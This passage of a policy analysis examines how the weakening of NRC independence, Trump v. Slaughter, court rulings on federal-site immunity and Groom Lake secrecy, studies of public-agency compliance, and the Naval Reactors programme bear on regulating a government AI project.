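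The administration also began sending the NRC's draft rules to a White House office for review, which was unprecedented for the agency. The White House said an executive order now required this of all agencies. ProPublica reported that two White House lawyers had joined the NRC's work on the rules, but the White House denied this.

Much of ProPublica's account concerns Seth Cohen, a lawyer who joined the government through Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency and later became DOE's chief counsel for nuclear policy. According to records of a 2025 meeting in Idaho, he told DOE officials to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". Cohen also sat on the committee overseeing the NRC's rule changes. ProPublica's sources said that at the NRC's offices he had handed out hats from Valar Atomics, which was seeking approval for a reactor. He did not respond to ProPublica's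 questions.

One official's boast does not prove that the NRC obeyed, but a DOE lawyer did help direct the revision of rules at an agency that Congress had separated from DOE's predecessor. One NRC official told ProPublica that colleagues hesitate to raise problems that the industry or the White House might dislike. ProPublica relied heavily on anonymous officials, so outsiders cannot easily check how common such hesitation was.

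The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to a GAO report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). About nine in ten departures were retirements or resignations, and the agency dismissed only four people. Most of the stakeholders and NRC officials whom GAO interviewed were not concerned about the agency's ability to ensure safety, but Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows".

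The NRC has requested $892.3 million for fiscal year 2027, roughly 8 per cent less than it received for 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026).

The NRC is also narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert body whose warning about Fermi 1 the AEC withheld in 1956. A rule published on 17 November 2026 would end the requirement to send the committee applications for licence renewals. The committee would also lose its right to recommend new rules and receive an answer within 90 days, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) explains. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections first. The committee's chairman said the rule reflected the committee's mission, and the commissioners can still ask the committee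 for particular studies.

### Speed and the old conflict of interest

The administration argues that the NRC was too slow. The NRC took almost 42 months to review a small reactor design by the company NuScale, and many of its rules suit large conventional plants rather than small reactors. For example, a rule on fence height makes little sense for a reactor buried underground. Acharya (2026) reported in *'Independence does not mean isolation'* that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says rising demand for electricity requires quicker licensing. Concern about delay is bipartisan. In 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which changed the NRC's mission so that the agency would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy.

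The NRC has since become faster. In September 2026 it approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, after 14 months rather than the 36 estimated earlier. This undermines the prediction that losing staff would slow every review. It also weakens the case for going around the NRC, because an independent regulator can apparently speed up. But a quick approval does not show how thorough the review was, and GAO considered it too soon to judge whether the NRC's new methods had made up for the lost staff.

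Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* accepts that some reviews need to be faster, but argues that moving authority to DOE risks recreating the conflict of interest that led Congress to break up the AEC. The comparison is only partly right, because the AEC licensed commercial power plants, whereas DOE authorises test reactors, and the commercial versions still need NRC approval. But DOE now promotes private reactors and approves them under rules it can rewrite itself, which makes it more like the AEC than it was when it regulated only its own sites.

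DOE's decisions can also affect the later NRC review. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets commercial licence applicants reuse analyses and test data from DOE and military projects. Critics warned that classified data might be hard for outsiders to check and that DOE accepts different levels of risk. The NRC replied that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to forego an independent review", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The NRC also added a passage confirming that its safety standards would not change.

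Good test data should make a review better as well as faster. The danger is that reviewers might treat DOE's judgement that a risk is acceptable as though it were data. A working prototype could also create the momentum that Justice Douglas warned of in the Fermi 1 case.

The 1974 separation worked only if reactor projects went to the NRC and the NRC was free to refuse them. The administration has weakened both conditions without amending the 1974 Act, by sending projects through an exempt agency and using its influence over the NRC's members, rules, budget and staff. An AI regulator with authority over companies could face the same problem. For instance, a company might train a model under contract to an exempt government laboratory, or a President might replace a regulator who objected.

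### *Trump v. Slaughter* and what protection remains

Congress has long allowed the President to remove members of many independent commissions only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down this protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law. Trump had fired its two Democratic members in 2025 without claiming that either had done anything wrong.

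Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so the President must be able to remove officers who exercise it on his behalf. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court, and the majority considered these powers plainly executive. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection against removal. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed nuclear energy first among the subjects that Congress had tried to distance from partisan politics.

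The case concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* says that similar removal protections at other agencies now appear to be "on precarious legal footing". Like the FTC, the NRC makes and enforces binding rules, so its commissioners would struggle to argue that the decision does not apply to them. Lower courts have begun to apply it to other agencies. *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in November a federal judge relied on the decision to reject a lawsuit by a former member of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents.

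The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, it refused to let Trump remove one of the bank's governors while her case continued, according to DLA Piper (2026). The majority in *Slaughter* said that the Federal Reserve may follow a tradition of national banks dating to the country's early years. A regulator of reactors or AI has no comparable history.

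A regulator inside the executive branch still has some protection. The Senate must confirm new commissioners, so a President cannot install loyal replacements on his own, although he can leave seats empty, as the DNFSB's lost quorum shows. In earlier cases the Court removed only the invalid clause and left the rest of the statute in force. If it does the same for the NRC, the agency would still have to hold hearings, publish its reasons and defend its decisions in court. These duties can expose a politically motivated decision, but they do little to protect a commissioner who is fired for refusing to make one.

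The position of ordinary staff is less certain. Civil service laws protect many federal workers from arbitrary dismissal, and earlier Supreme Court decisions support those laws. But a legal expert quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found it notable that the majority did not expressly exempt them from its reasoning.

The Court also left open whether Congress can protect the jobs of members of a body that exercises no executive power. A purely advisory board might qualify, but a regulator that can order a government project to stop almost certainly would not.

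## Defence exemptions and the legal limits on one agency regulating another

Even a regulator whose members the President cannot easily remove may have no authority over the government's own sites. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts federal law above state law, and courts infer from it that a state cannot regulate federal activities unless Congress permits it. Sovereign immunity means that nobody can sue or fine a government unless that government has consented by law. Congress can waive both protections, but courts have often disagreed with the states about whether it has done so.

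### State permits for federal sites

In 1920 the U.S. Supreme Court held that Maryland could not require a federal postal driver to have a state driving licence. Justice Holmes reasoned that a state could not make a federal employee stop work until a state officer had judged him competent. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Court applied the same principle to whole military bases and factories.

Congress had asked federal agencies since 1959 to help reduce air pollution, but let them decide how much was practicable. By 1970 a Senate committee considered the agencies "notoriously laggard". Congress then amended the Clean Air Act so that federal sites had to meet state "requirements" on air pollution to the same extent as anyone else. Kentucky's rules, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved in 1972, banned operating any source of air pollution without a state permit.

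Kentucky asked for permit applications from several Army sites, including Fort Knox, and from two power plants of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity producer. It also asked the AEC to apply for a permit for its uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, which Union Carbide ran under contract. The agencies replied that they did not need permits, although each supplied or offered the information required on the application form.

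Kentucky sued and lost in every court. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that a state may regulate federal sites only where Congress has given "clear and unambiguous" permission. The 1970 amendment clearly required federal sites to meet the state's emission limits and deadlines, but it did not mention permits. The Court thought a permit was different in kind from an emission limit, because a site without a permit would have to close even if it obeyed every other rule.

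Kentucky argued that limits were meaningless without permits, which were its only means of making a site hand over data and keep to a schedule. The majority answered that this assumed only the states could enforce the limits. The obvious alternative was EPA, but its regional head had already told federal sites that they need not apply for permits, and the lower courts had held that EPA could choose whether to take action against those sites.

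The Court reached the same result for state water permits on the same day, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Other End-of-Term Supreme Court Decisions* (1976). Congress responded that October by passing a hazardous-waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, that expressly required federal sites to obtain permits. In 1977 it amended the air and water pollution laws to do the same.

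States now use this power routinely, even at military sites. In January 2026 the New Mexico Environment Department (2026) invited public comments on a change to the hazardous-waste permit for the Army's White Sands Missile Range. The department intended to approve the change, but state law allowed it to refuse.

### Fines for past violations

A permit is less useful if nobody can punish violations. Ohio sued DOE in 1986 over the Fernald uranium plant, seeking $250,000 in civil penalties among other remedies. DOE conceded that Fernald had contaminated soil, air and water with radioactive materials and had exceeded some of the limits in its water permit. The plant also lacked the hazardous-waste permit that federal law required. Ohio and DOE settled nearly all of the case, but not the question of whether a state could fine a federal agency for past violations.

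In *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), reproduced in Environmental Law Reporter, the Supreme Court held that Congress had not consented to punitive fines against DOE under either the Clean Water Act or the hazardous-waste law. Justice David Souter's opinion distinguished punitive fines, which penalise past violations, from coercive fines, which a court imposes to make someone obey an order and can keep increasing until they do. DOE accepted that courts could impose coercive fines on it.

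Both laws allowed penalties against a "person" and defined the word to include states and cities, but did not list the United States. They also allowed citizens to sue "any person", expressly including the United States. Ohio argued that this made the federal government liable for the penalties. The Court read the wider definition as applying only to citizens' right to sue.

The Clean Water Act was harder to read in the government's favour, because it made the United States liable for "civil penalties arising under Federal law". Souter admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain the phrase and suggested that perhaps "someone was careless". But he applied the rule that any doubt about a waiver of immunity favours the government. Three justices dissented in part. Justice Byron White wrote that the Act's plain words made the government liable, and that the majority had taken a powerful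 weapon away from the states.

Souter acknowledged that an agency might break the law where the threat of a punitive fine would have made it comply. He thought a court order backed by coercive fines could still be a strong deterrent, since an agency that ignored the order could end up paying just as much. That reasoning works for a leaking tank, which a court can order an agency to repair, but less well for a violation that ends before the case reaches a judge. If a government laboratory skipped a required safety test and finished training a model in three months, a coercive fine would come too late to affect the decision to skip the test.

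### The Federal Facility Compliance Act

Less than six months later, Congress reversed the hazardous waste part of the decision in the *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992*. The amended law, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, largely removes the Court's distinction by waiving federal immunity from civil and administrative penalties "regardless of whether such penalties or fines are punitive or coercive in nature". Federal agencies must also pay reasonable charges for permits, reviews and inspections, so states do not have to bear the cost of supervising them.

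After the act, a state could seek penalties from a federal agency without first winning a court order and waiting for the agency to disobey it. In December 2014, for example, New Mexico proposed more than $54 million in penalties against DOE and its contractors over violations at Los Alamos and at an underground waste repository where a drum had burst and released radioactive material. The parties settled the following year for about $73 million, mostly for road, water and other projects in the state. Federal taxpayers bore most of the cost, which is a standing objection to fining a government, but DOE still had to answer publicly to an official it could not appoint or dismiss.

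The act treats federal employees differently from their agencies. Employees are not personally liable for civil penalties for acts within their official duties. They can face criminal fines or prison under hazardous-waste laws, but prosecutors cannot charge the department itself. An official asked to approve dumping they know is illegal therefore has a personal reason to refuse, but the department faces no criminal liability for a budget that made the dumping likely.

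DOE also obtained special treatment for mixed waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous. The law restricts how long anyone may store such waste, and DOE had large amounts that it could not yet treat. Congress gave all agencies three years before they could be fined for violating the storage limits. After that, DOE remained immune from those fines as long as it followed an approved treatment plan and an order enforcing the plan. This was sensible because treatment plants for the waste did not exist.

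The act amended only the hazardous-waste law, so the Supreme Court's ruling on the Clean Water Act still stands. A state's power to punish a federal site can therefore depend on whether a chemical is in a drum or in a river. A state that wanted to fine a federal laboratory for breaking an AI safety law would face the same presumption of immunity and need an equally explicit waiver from Congress.

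### Secrecy at Groom Lake

The hazardous-waste law lets the President exempt a federal site from any of its requirements if he determines that doing so is in the "paramount interest of the United States". An exemption lasts up to a year, and the President must make a new determination to extend it. An agency's lack of money is not a valid reason for an exemption unless the President asked Congress for the money and Congress refused. The Clean Air Act of 1970 contained almost identical terms, and a medical-waste law in the U.S. Code repeats them.

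Former workers at a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, popularly known as Area 51, brought the best-known case about this power. They said that open burning of hazardous waste had poisoned them. In 1994 they and Helen Frost, a dead worker's widow, filed one lawsuit accusing the Air Force of breaking the waste law and another accusing EPA of failing to inspect the site. The Ninth Circuit decided the appeals in both lawsuits in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998).

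The suit against the Air Force failed because of the state secrets privilege, a rule of evidence that lets the government keep military secrets out of court. The head of the department must claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, and a judge must be satisfied that disclosure would be dangerous. Once the judge accepts the claim, the other side cannot overcome it, however badly it needs the evidence.

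Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall claimed the privilege for ten categories of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". She relied partly on the "mosaic theory" that an enemy could combine harmless facts to reveal a secret. The Air Force would not confirm or deny that the site had ever held hazardous waste. Without evidence of waste, the workers could not prove any of their claims. The Ninth Circuit read classified statements that the workers never saw, then held that the subject of the case was itself a state secret and that the suit had to end.

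The workers had argued that Congress intended the presidential exemption to replace the privilege. The court disagreed because the exemption excuses a site from the law, while the privilege only withholds evidence. A secret site can therefore have the same legal duties as a factory even if nobody can prove in court that it has broken them. The Supreme Court refused to hear the workers' appeal in November 1998 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case*, 1998).

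The suit against EPA achieved more. EPA staff inspected the site between December 1994 and March 1995 and gave their report to Nevada officials with the right security clearances. EPA and the Air Force also signed an agreement on future compliance. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that EPA had acted as a result of the lawsuit, but dismissed this part of the case because the workers had already got the inspection they wanted.

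The law also required EPA to publish the inspection report. The trial judge found no exception for classified information and gave EPA time to obtain a presidential exemption, which President Clinton signed on 29 September 1995. *Presidential Determination No. 95-45* (1995) excused the site for one year from any waste rule that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorised people, and left every other requirement in force. Clinton (1996) told Congress that the aim was to remove uncertainty created by the lawsuit. President Carter had gone much further in 1980 by exempting Fort Allen, a base in Puerto Rico, entirely from the hazardous-waste law and other environmental laws.

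The workers objected that Clinton had created a "rolling exemption" that would cover anything officials later chose to classify. The objection had some merit, because the President had not examined each document. But the court upheld the exemption, saying that Congress had left the question of paramount interest to the President's discretion.

Presidents renewed the exemption for several years. George W. Bush's *Message to the Congress on the United States Air Force Operating Location* (2003) reported a renewal made the previous September, and the White House (2003) issued another that autumn. The law originally required the President to report all exemptions, with his reasons, every January, but that requirement ended in May 2000, so Bush's report was voluntary.

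*1994-1997 EPA Reports on Area 51 / Groom Lake / Nellis*, a records request on MuckRock, claims that the President last renewed the exemption in 2003. If so, the government may now be relying on an argument the Ninth Circuit did not decide, that the criminal law against disclosing classified information overrides the duty to publish. An exemption's expiry date forces a President to decide again only if the agency cannot do without the exemption.

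### Military exemptions in wildlife law

Congress has written several exemptions for the armed forces into wildlife laws, and they differ greatly in how much they require of officials. In 2002 a federal judge ruled that Navy bombing practice on a Pacific island broke the Migratory Bird Treaty Act because it killed protected birds without a permit. That December Congress allowed the armed forces to kill birds incidentally during "military readiness activities". No official has to find that an exercise is important enough to justify the deaths, and the exemption never expires. Under a later rule, the armed forces must still confer with the Fish and Wildlife Service if an exercise could significantly harm a bird population.

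In 2003, Congress allowed the Secretary of Defense to exempt "any action or category of actions" from the Marine Mammal Protection Act after determining that this is necessary for national defence. The Secretary must first confer with the department that protects the species, and must notify the armed services committees within 30 days. An exemption lasts at most two years, but the Secretary can issue another. The Defense Department used this power for sonar exercises in 2006 and 2007, on condition that ships took specified precautions to protect marine mammals.

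The Endangered Species Act contains a stronger defence exemption. A committee of senior officials can exempt federal projects from the act's main protections, and it must do so if the Secretary of Defense finds that national security requires it. A 2003 amendment also bars the Interior Department from designating critical habitat on a military base if the department has found in writing that the base's conservation plan benefits the species.

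The amendment on critical habitat leaves the decision to grant an exemption to the wildlife regulator, while the marine mammal law leaves it to the head of the department that wants to hold the exercise. A written finding from an official with a stake in the outcome is weaker evidence of need than one from a regulator, but it still identifies who made the decision, so Congress can question that person.

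### Disputes between federal agencies

Federal departments rarely sue each other. Courts decide disputes between opposed parties, but two departments that answer to the same President are parts of one government, and the President can settle their disagreement by telling them what to do. The Justice Department also represents most agencies in court, so it would have to argue both sides. Courts have occasionally heard disputes within the executive branch, as in 1974, when a special prosecutor demanded tapes from President Nixon.

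Federal agencies in a dispute with each other negotiate or ask someone higher up to decide. Executive Order 12088, from 1978, sends pollution disputes that EPA cannot resolve to the Office of Management and Budget. A 1979 executive order requires agencies whose heads the President can remove at will to take legal disputes to the Attorney General before going to court. If lower courts apply *Trump v. Slaughter* broadly, that requirement could cover more regulators.

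These procedures are quicker and cheaper than litigation, and they let the President weigh safety against other national goals. But the officials who settle a dispute do not have to hear from the public, and they may never publish their reasons. A regulator that expects the White House to side with the military or DOE may choose not to raise the dispute.

The Federal Facility Compliance Act strengthened EPA's authority over hazardous waste at federal agencies. EPA must take administrative action against a federal agency in the same circumstances as it would against a private company, and must put any settlement in a formal order. An EPA order does not become final until the agency has had a chance to confer with the EPA Administrator. The agency cannot veto the order, but its head can still ask the President to intervene.

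The two sides of such a dispute can be close. In the Groom Lake suits, the same team of Justice Department lawyers defended both EPA and the Air Force. The workers asked the court to disqualify the team, arguing that the lawyers might learn incriminating facts from the Air Force while EPA was investigating it. The Ninth Circuit refused because the workers were not the lawyers' clients and neither agency had complained. Both agencies wanted the suits dismissed, so they had little reason to object.

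States and workers brought the main cases against federal sites, with Kentucky suing over air permits, Ohio over Fernald and the workers over Groom Lake. These cases suggest that a federal regulator's formal power over other agencies may achieve little unless states or private citizens can also sue when the regulator fails to use it.

### Compensation for people harmed

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for injuries caused by the negligence of federal employees. It excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", even if the employee abused that discretion. Courts apply this exception when no statute, regulation or policy told the employee exactly what to do, and the decision was the kind that could involve weighing social, economic or political goals.

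The exception protected the AEC's nuclear tests. More than a thousand people sued over cancers and other harm they blamed on fallout from explosions in Nevada in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah ruled for some of them, finding that the AEC had been negligent in monitoring the fallout and warning people about it. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987. It held that deciding how much to monitor and warn was part of the AEC's discretion in planning the tests, so it did not matter whether the agency had been careless. Congress set up a programme of fixed payments in 1990, more than 30 years after many of the tests.

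The exception exists to keep judges from using negligence suits to second-guess policy. Without it, an agency might avoid useful but risky work for fear of having to pay damages. But the exception is strongest where an agency has the most freedom to decide how careful to be, which is also where people most need some other check.

Officials lose this protection when they ignore a specific instruction. In 1988 the Supreme Court allowed a suit by the family of a child who had caught polio from a vaccine. The family claimed that federal officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that regulations required. If a law required a government laboratory to run particular tests before training an AI model, skipping them could lead to a valid claim, but a law that only required it to manage risks appropriately would probably leave its choices protected.

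The Tort Claims Act does not cover negligence by independent contractors, so someone harmed by work at a contractor-operated laboratory would usually have to sue the company or university that runs it. The Price-Anderson indemnity would not cover harm from an AI system.

### Exemption by category and by case

Some of these exemptions remove a whole category of activity from a regulator's authority. The Atomic Energy Act does this for most DOE facilities, and the migratory bird law does it for military exercises. AI laws that exclude national security work do the same. Once an activity is exempt in this way, nobody has to justify leaving it unregulated. The regulator has no reason to collect information about it, and Congress may not learn how often the exemption applies.

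Under a case-by-case exemption, such as those in the hazardous-waste and marine mammal laws, the law applies until a named official decides that it should not. The official has to decide again when the exemption expires, and can limit the exemption to the requirement causing the difficulty, as Clinton did at Groom Lake.

Category exemptions are predictable and avoid drawing attention to secret work. Clinton's published order, by contrast, confirmed that the Air Force had a secret site near Groom Lake. Case-by-case exemptions can also become routine. Courts rarely question a President's judgement about national security, and Congress let the duty to report exemptions from waste law lapse.

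The difference still mattered at Groom Lake. Because the waste law covered military sites, EPA had a duty to inspect a base the government barely acknowledged, and the workers could sue when it did not. If Congress had excluded military sites from the law altogether, EPA would have had no duty for the workers to enforce.

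## Whether public bodies comply less than private firms

In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal argued that a public agency can escape rules a company would have to follow, with help from allies in the legislature, the courts and interest groups. For decades the evidence came mostly from case studies, especially of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which resisted applying the Endangered Species Act to its Tellico Dam, lost in court, and then got Congress to exempt the dam. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro tested the idea on thousands of public and private facilities.

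### Why an agency might break more rules

Konisky and Teodoro assume that firms and agencies both obey a rule when obeying it is less of a burden than breaking it. A new filter costs the same for a public water utility as for a private one. But a private company can usually pass the cost on to its customers, while the manager of a public utility must persuade politicians to raise rates or find the money elsewhere. Compliance therefore takes more political effort for the agency.

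A public agency tends to suffer less than a private firm for breaking a rule. A firm can be fined and lose customers and investors, and in extreme cases a regulator can close it and let a competitor take its place. EPA could not realistically threaten to close the US Navy. When an agency is fined, the public that the regulator serves pays, and the law may limit the penalties a regulator can impose on an agency. Agencies are also more likely than firms to get a penalty overturned by appealing to courts or legislators.

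Regulators can anticipate all this. They may also depend on an agency's services or sympathise with its managers as fellow public servants. Konisky and Teodoro therefore expected public agencies to commit more violations than private firms and to receive severe penalties less often. Their theory does not depend on public managers being careless or incompetent.

### What the comparison found

The study used two laws under which public and private facilities do the same work and must meet the same standards. For the Clean Air Act, it covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 per cent of the plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it covered 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. About 89 per cent of the utilities were public.

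Comparing hospitals with other hospitals is fairer than comparing, say, a city incinerator with a private aluminium smelter. Konisky and Teodoro also used statistical models to allow for a facility's size, its past violations, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years. The results for public facilities, compared with similar private ones, were:

| Outcome | Absolute difference | Percentage reported | Statistically significant? |
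|---|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance with the Clean Air Act | 1 percentage point higher | 9% higher | Yes |
| High-priority Clean Air Act violation | 1 percentage point higher | 20% higher | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 0.02 more a year | 14% higher | Yes |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 0.18 more a year | 29% higher | Yes |
| Any sanction for a Clean Air Act violation | Rounds to zero | 1% lower | No |
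| Fine for a Clean Air Act violation | 5 percentage points lower | 20% lower | Yes |
| Formal action for a drinking water violation | 3 percentage points lower | 3% lower | No |

The percentages for violations are relative. On average, just over 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance, so a difference of one percentage point is about 9 per cent of that average. High-priority violations, which usually mean breaking pollution limits, were about half as common, so one point is a larger share of their average. For drinking water, the gap amounts to one extra health violation a year for every 50 public utilities, and one extra monitoring violation for every five or six.

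The 20 per cent figure for fines is also relative. The 3 per cent figure for formal action against water utilities appears to be absolute, which would make the relative difference larger. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, a press release about the study, lists all these percentages without distinguishing relative from absolute differences.

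The evidence that regulators are more lenient with public bodies is weaker than the evidence on violations, because only the difference in fines was statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the result for formal action is still meaningful because their data cover nearly every relevant facility rather than a sample. Such complete data show that the difference occurred, but they don't show that public ownership caused it.

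The gap in compliance may not be general either. When Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities across all types of large air polluters, the public ones still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They think the facilities were too varied for a clear comparison. Some violations also go unrecorded. If regulators are more lenient about recording violations by public bodies, the true gap is larger than the recorded one.

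### Later studies

Fu, Liu and Swallow, in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020), linked more than 2 million drinking water violations to the ownership of the utilities and controlled for differences between municipalities. Like Konisky and Teodoro, they found that public utilities committed more health-related violations than private ones. But they found that public utilities committed fewer monitoring and reporting violations, where Konisky and Teodoro had found more. Konisky and Teodoro had considered monitoring violations the better test of management, because a polluted river can cause health violations that no manager could prevent. Their study left out small utilities, which may explain part of the disagreement.

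Fu and colleagues suggest that some private utilities skip tests on purpose, because a missed sample costs them little and contamination is expensive to fix. They found in official records that many private utilities had missed a required sample and never supplied it. Private utilities may therefore have fewer health violations partly because they find less of the contamination in their water. An AI developer, public or private, could have the same reason to skip a test that might reveal a dangerous capability.

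The economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson challenge the theory more directly. The University of Kansas's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises their research on compliance with the Clean Water Act at 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states from 1997 to 2016. Government facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took action against them, while action against private facilities had no significant effect. If penalties mattered less to agencies than to firms, the results should have been the opposite.

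Earnhart and Jacobson found that municipal sewage plants broke discharge limits more often than private facilities did, but regulators also took action against them more often. Other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, broke the limits less often than private ones, although regulators gave them less attention. The economists suggest that public managers may respond to institutional and other non-financial pressures, which the simple comparison of costs leaves out. Public ownership thus seems to improve or worsen compliance depending on the type of facility and the rule.

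### How a national AI project would differ

Local governments owned about nine in ten of the 4,329 public facilities in Konisky and Teodoro's study, and only 137 were federal. The compliance gap also appeared among the federal facilities, but these included just 15 power plants and 49 hospitals, so this result is fragile.

In some ways a national AI project should find it easier to comply than a town's water utility. The utility may have to raise bills to pay for a new treatment plant, and its customers can vote against the officials who raised them. A national project could use funding from Congress or computing donated by companies, and safety tests would probably take up a small part of its budget. Regulators would also have only a few sites to inspect. If Earnhart and Jacobson are right about non-financial pressures, public criticism from a regulator could influence the project's managers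 even without a fine.

But delay may matter more than money for an AI project racing a foreign rival. Its leaders might believe that taking six months to fix a problem would defeat the project's purpose, whereas a water utility could take that long and still serve its own.

Both drinking water studies also depended on an established regulator with precise standards. EPA regulates more than 90 drinking water contaminants, and utilities must publish annual reports on water quality and promptly tell customers about violations. No AI regulator has comparable standards for dangerous capabilities. Few outsiders would know whether a classified project had broken a rule, which would weaken the public pressure that may make government facilities respond to enforcement.

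An AI project would have stronger political protection than most facilities in these studies. The Tennessee Valley Authority had to go to Congress for its exemption, while the head of a national AI project might only need to persuade the President who had ordered it. A regulator would also find it hard to threaten closure if the government had only one such project. These differences suggest that compliance would be a bigger problem for a national AI project than for the public bodies in the sample, although the percentages cannot be used to estimate how much bigger.

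Teodoro and Konisky (2015) argue in *Environmental Regulation* that the causes of noncompliance are political, so the most effective remedies probably are too. They suggest subsidies to help agencies comply, stronger leadership within those agencies, better incentives for regulators, and more openness about the costs of compliance. They also mention privatisation, but Konisky warned in the university's press release that it can reduce accountability.

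### The Naval Reactors programme

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, known as Naval Reactors, is an important counterexample because it largely regulates itself yet has a strong safety record. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it from 1948 until 1982, working with the Atomic Energy Commission and then its successors. The programme reports that by December 2024 it was running 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation, and that it has never had a reactor accident or a radioactive release that harmed people or the environment (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025).

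This account covers the programme's reactors, not the ships as a whole. Two American nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion*, sank in the 1960s with everyone aboard. The account is also the programme's own, though outsiders have checked parts of it. EPA and state governments have tested the environment around the ships' home ports and found no discernible effect. The programme reports that a 2022 Johns Hopkins University study of more than 370,000 shipyard workers found no cancer risk linked to radiation exposure. A large release in port would be hard to hide from these outsiders, although a minor fault on a submarine at sea might stay secret.

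Naval Reactors belongs to both the Navy and DOE. Its director is an admiral who also serves as a deputy administrator of NNSA. Its headquarters sets the technical standards, approves designs and inspects the work. Neither the NRC nor the DNFSB has authority over its reactors. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards can review naval reactors, but NRC's *ACRS Review Under Atomic Energy Act* lists such reviews among the duties the commission refers to the committee, separately from the reviews the law requires. EPA and state officials inspect the programme's laboratories under air, water and hazardous-waste laws.

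Naval Reactors has operated safely for decades while regulating itself, but this doesn't show that self-regulation usually works, since people study the programme partly because it succeeded. The AEC's Hanford site was also exempt from licensing and had a far worse record.

### What an AI project could copy

Two senior Naval Reactors officials, Thomas Beckett and Storm Kauffman, explained the programme's methods to the DNFSB after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. In the transcript published by the Department of Energy, Beckett warned that the lessons might not transfer to organisations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience.

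The director serves for eight years, which Beckett considered very important. A director who stays that long is more likely to face the consequences of an early shortcut. Under the order in 10 U.S.C. Chapter 601, the Secretaries of Energy and the Navy can end the term early only if both agree. This protects the director from one impatient department, but not from a President who can instruct both Secretaries. Congress could easily give the head of an AI project a similar term. However, eight years spans many generations of AI models, so a director's early experience might become outdated faster than with reactors.

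**Technical authority.** When Beckett testified, Naval Reactors headquarters had about 380 staff, roughly half of them engineers. Contractors draft technical standards, but headquarters reviews them in detail and must approve most departures from them in writing. Kauffman said the government could not argue effectively with its contractors unless its own staff were equally competent. Naval Reactors recruits mainly from universities and puts new engineers through a six-month school. An AI project could build a similar staff, but it would have to compete with AI companies for people and keep them for years.

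The same organisation designs a reactor, oversees its operation and disposes of it, so it cannot leave a problem for another agency to clean up. An AI project could likewise make one office responsible for a model from the choice of training data until nobody uses it. This would be harder than with a reactor because other agencies could copy the model and train it further, so the office would need to control every copy.

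Naval Reactors has representatives at laboratories and shipyards who can stop work they consider unsafe. If a representative has a training reactor shut down, it cannot restart without the director's agreement. An AI project could give its safety staff the same power over a training run. This may be the easiest feature to copy, because developers routinely save a model's progress and can resume training later. But the final decision would still belong to a director who was also responsible for finishing the model.

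Several people report to the director independently, so no single manager can easily hide a problem. Kauffman said the director at the time expected disagreement and was sceptical when his staff reported none. When a ship needed an urgent answer, he and his staff sometimes chose the more cautious option until they could study the problem further. An AI project could adopt the same reporting lines, but listening to critics depends more on the people in charge.

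Other reasons for the programme's success were more technical than managerial. After trying a liquid-metal reactor in one early submarine, the Navy used pressurised-water reactors in all its later nuclear ships. Its engineers could therefore improve a design they understood and build in wide safety margins. A frontier AI project aims to build systems more capable than any that exist, and its staff have no comparable experience.

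Naval reactors also usually need the same qualities for safety as for military performance. A reactor failure can leave a submarine without power and endanger the crew, who live close to the reactor. An AI model, by contrast, can do its job well and still be dangerous, and making it safer may delay it or make it less useful.

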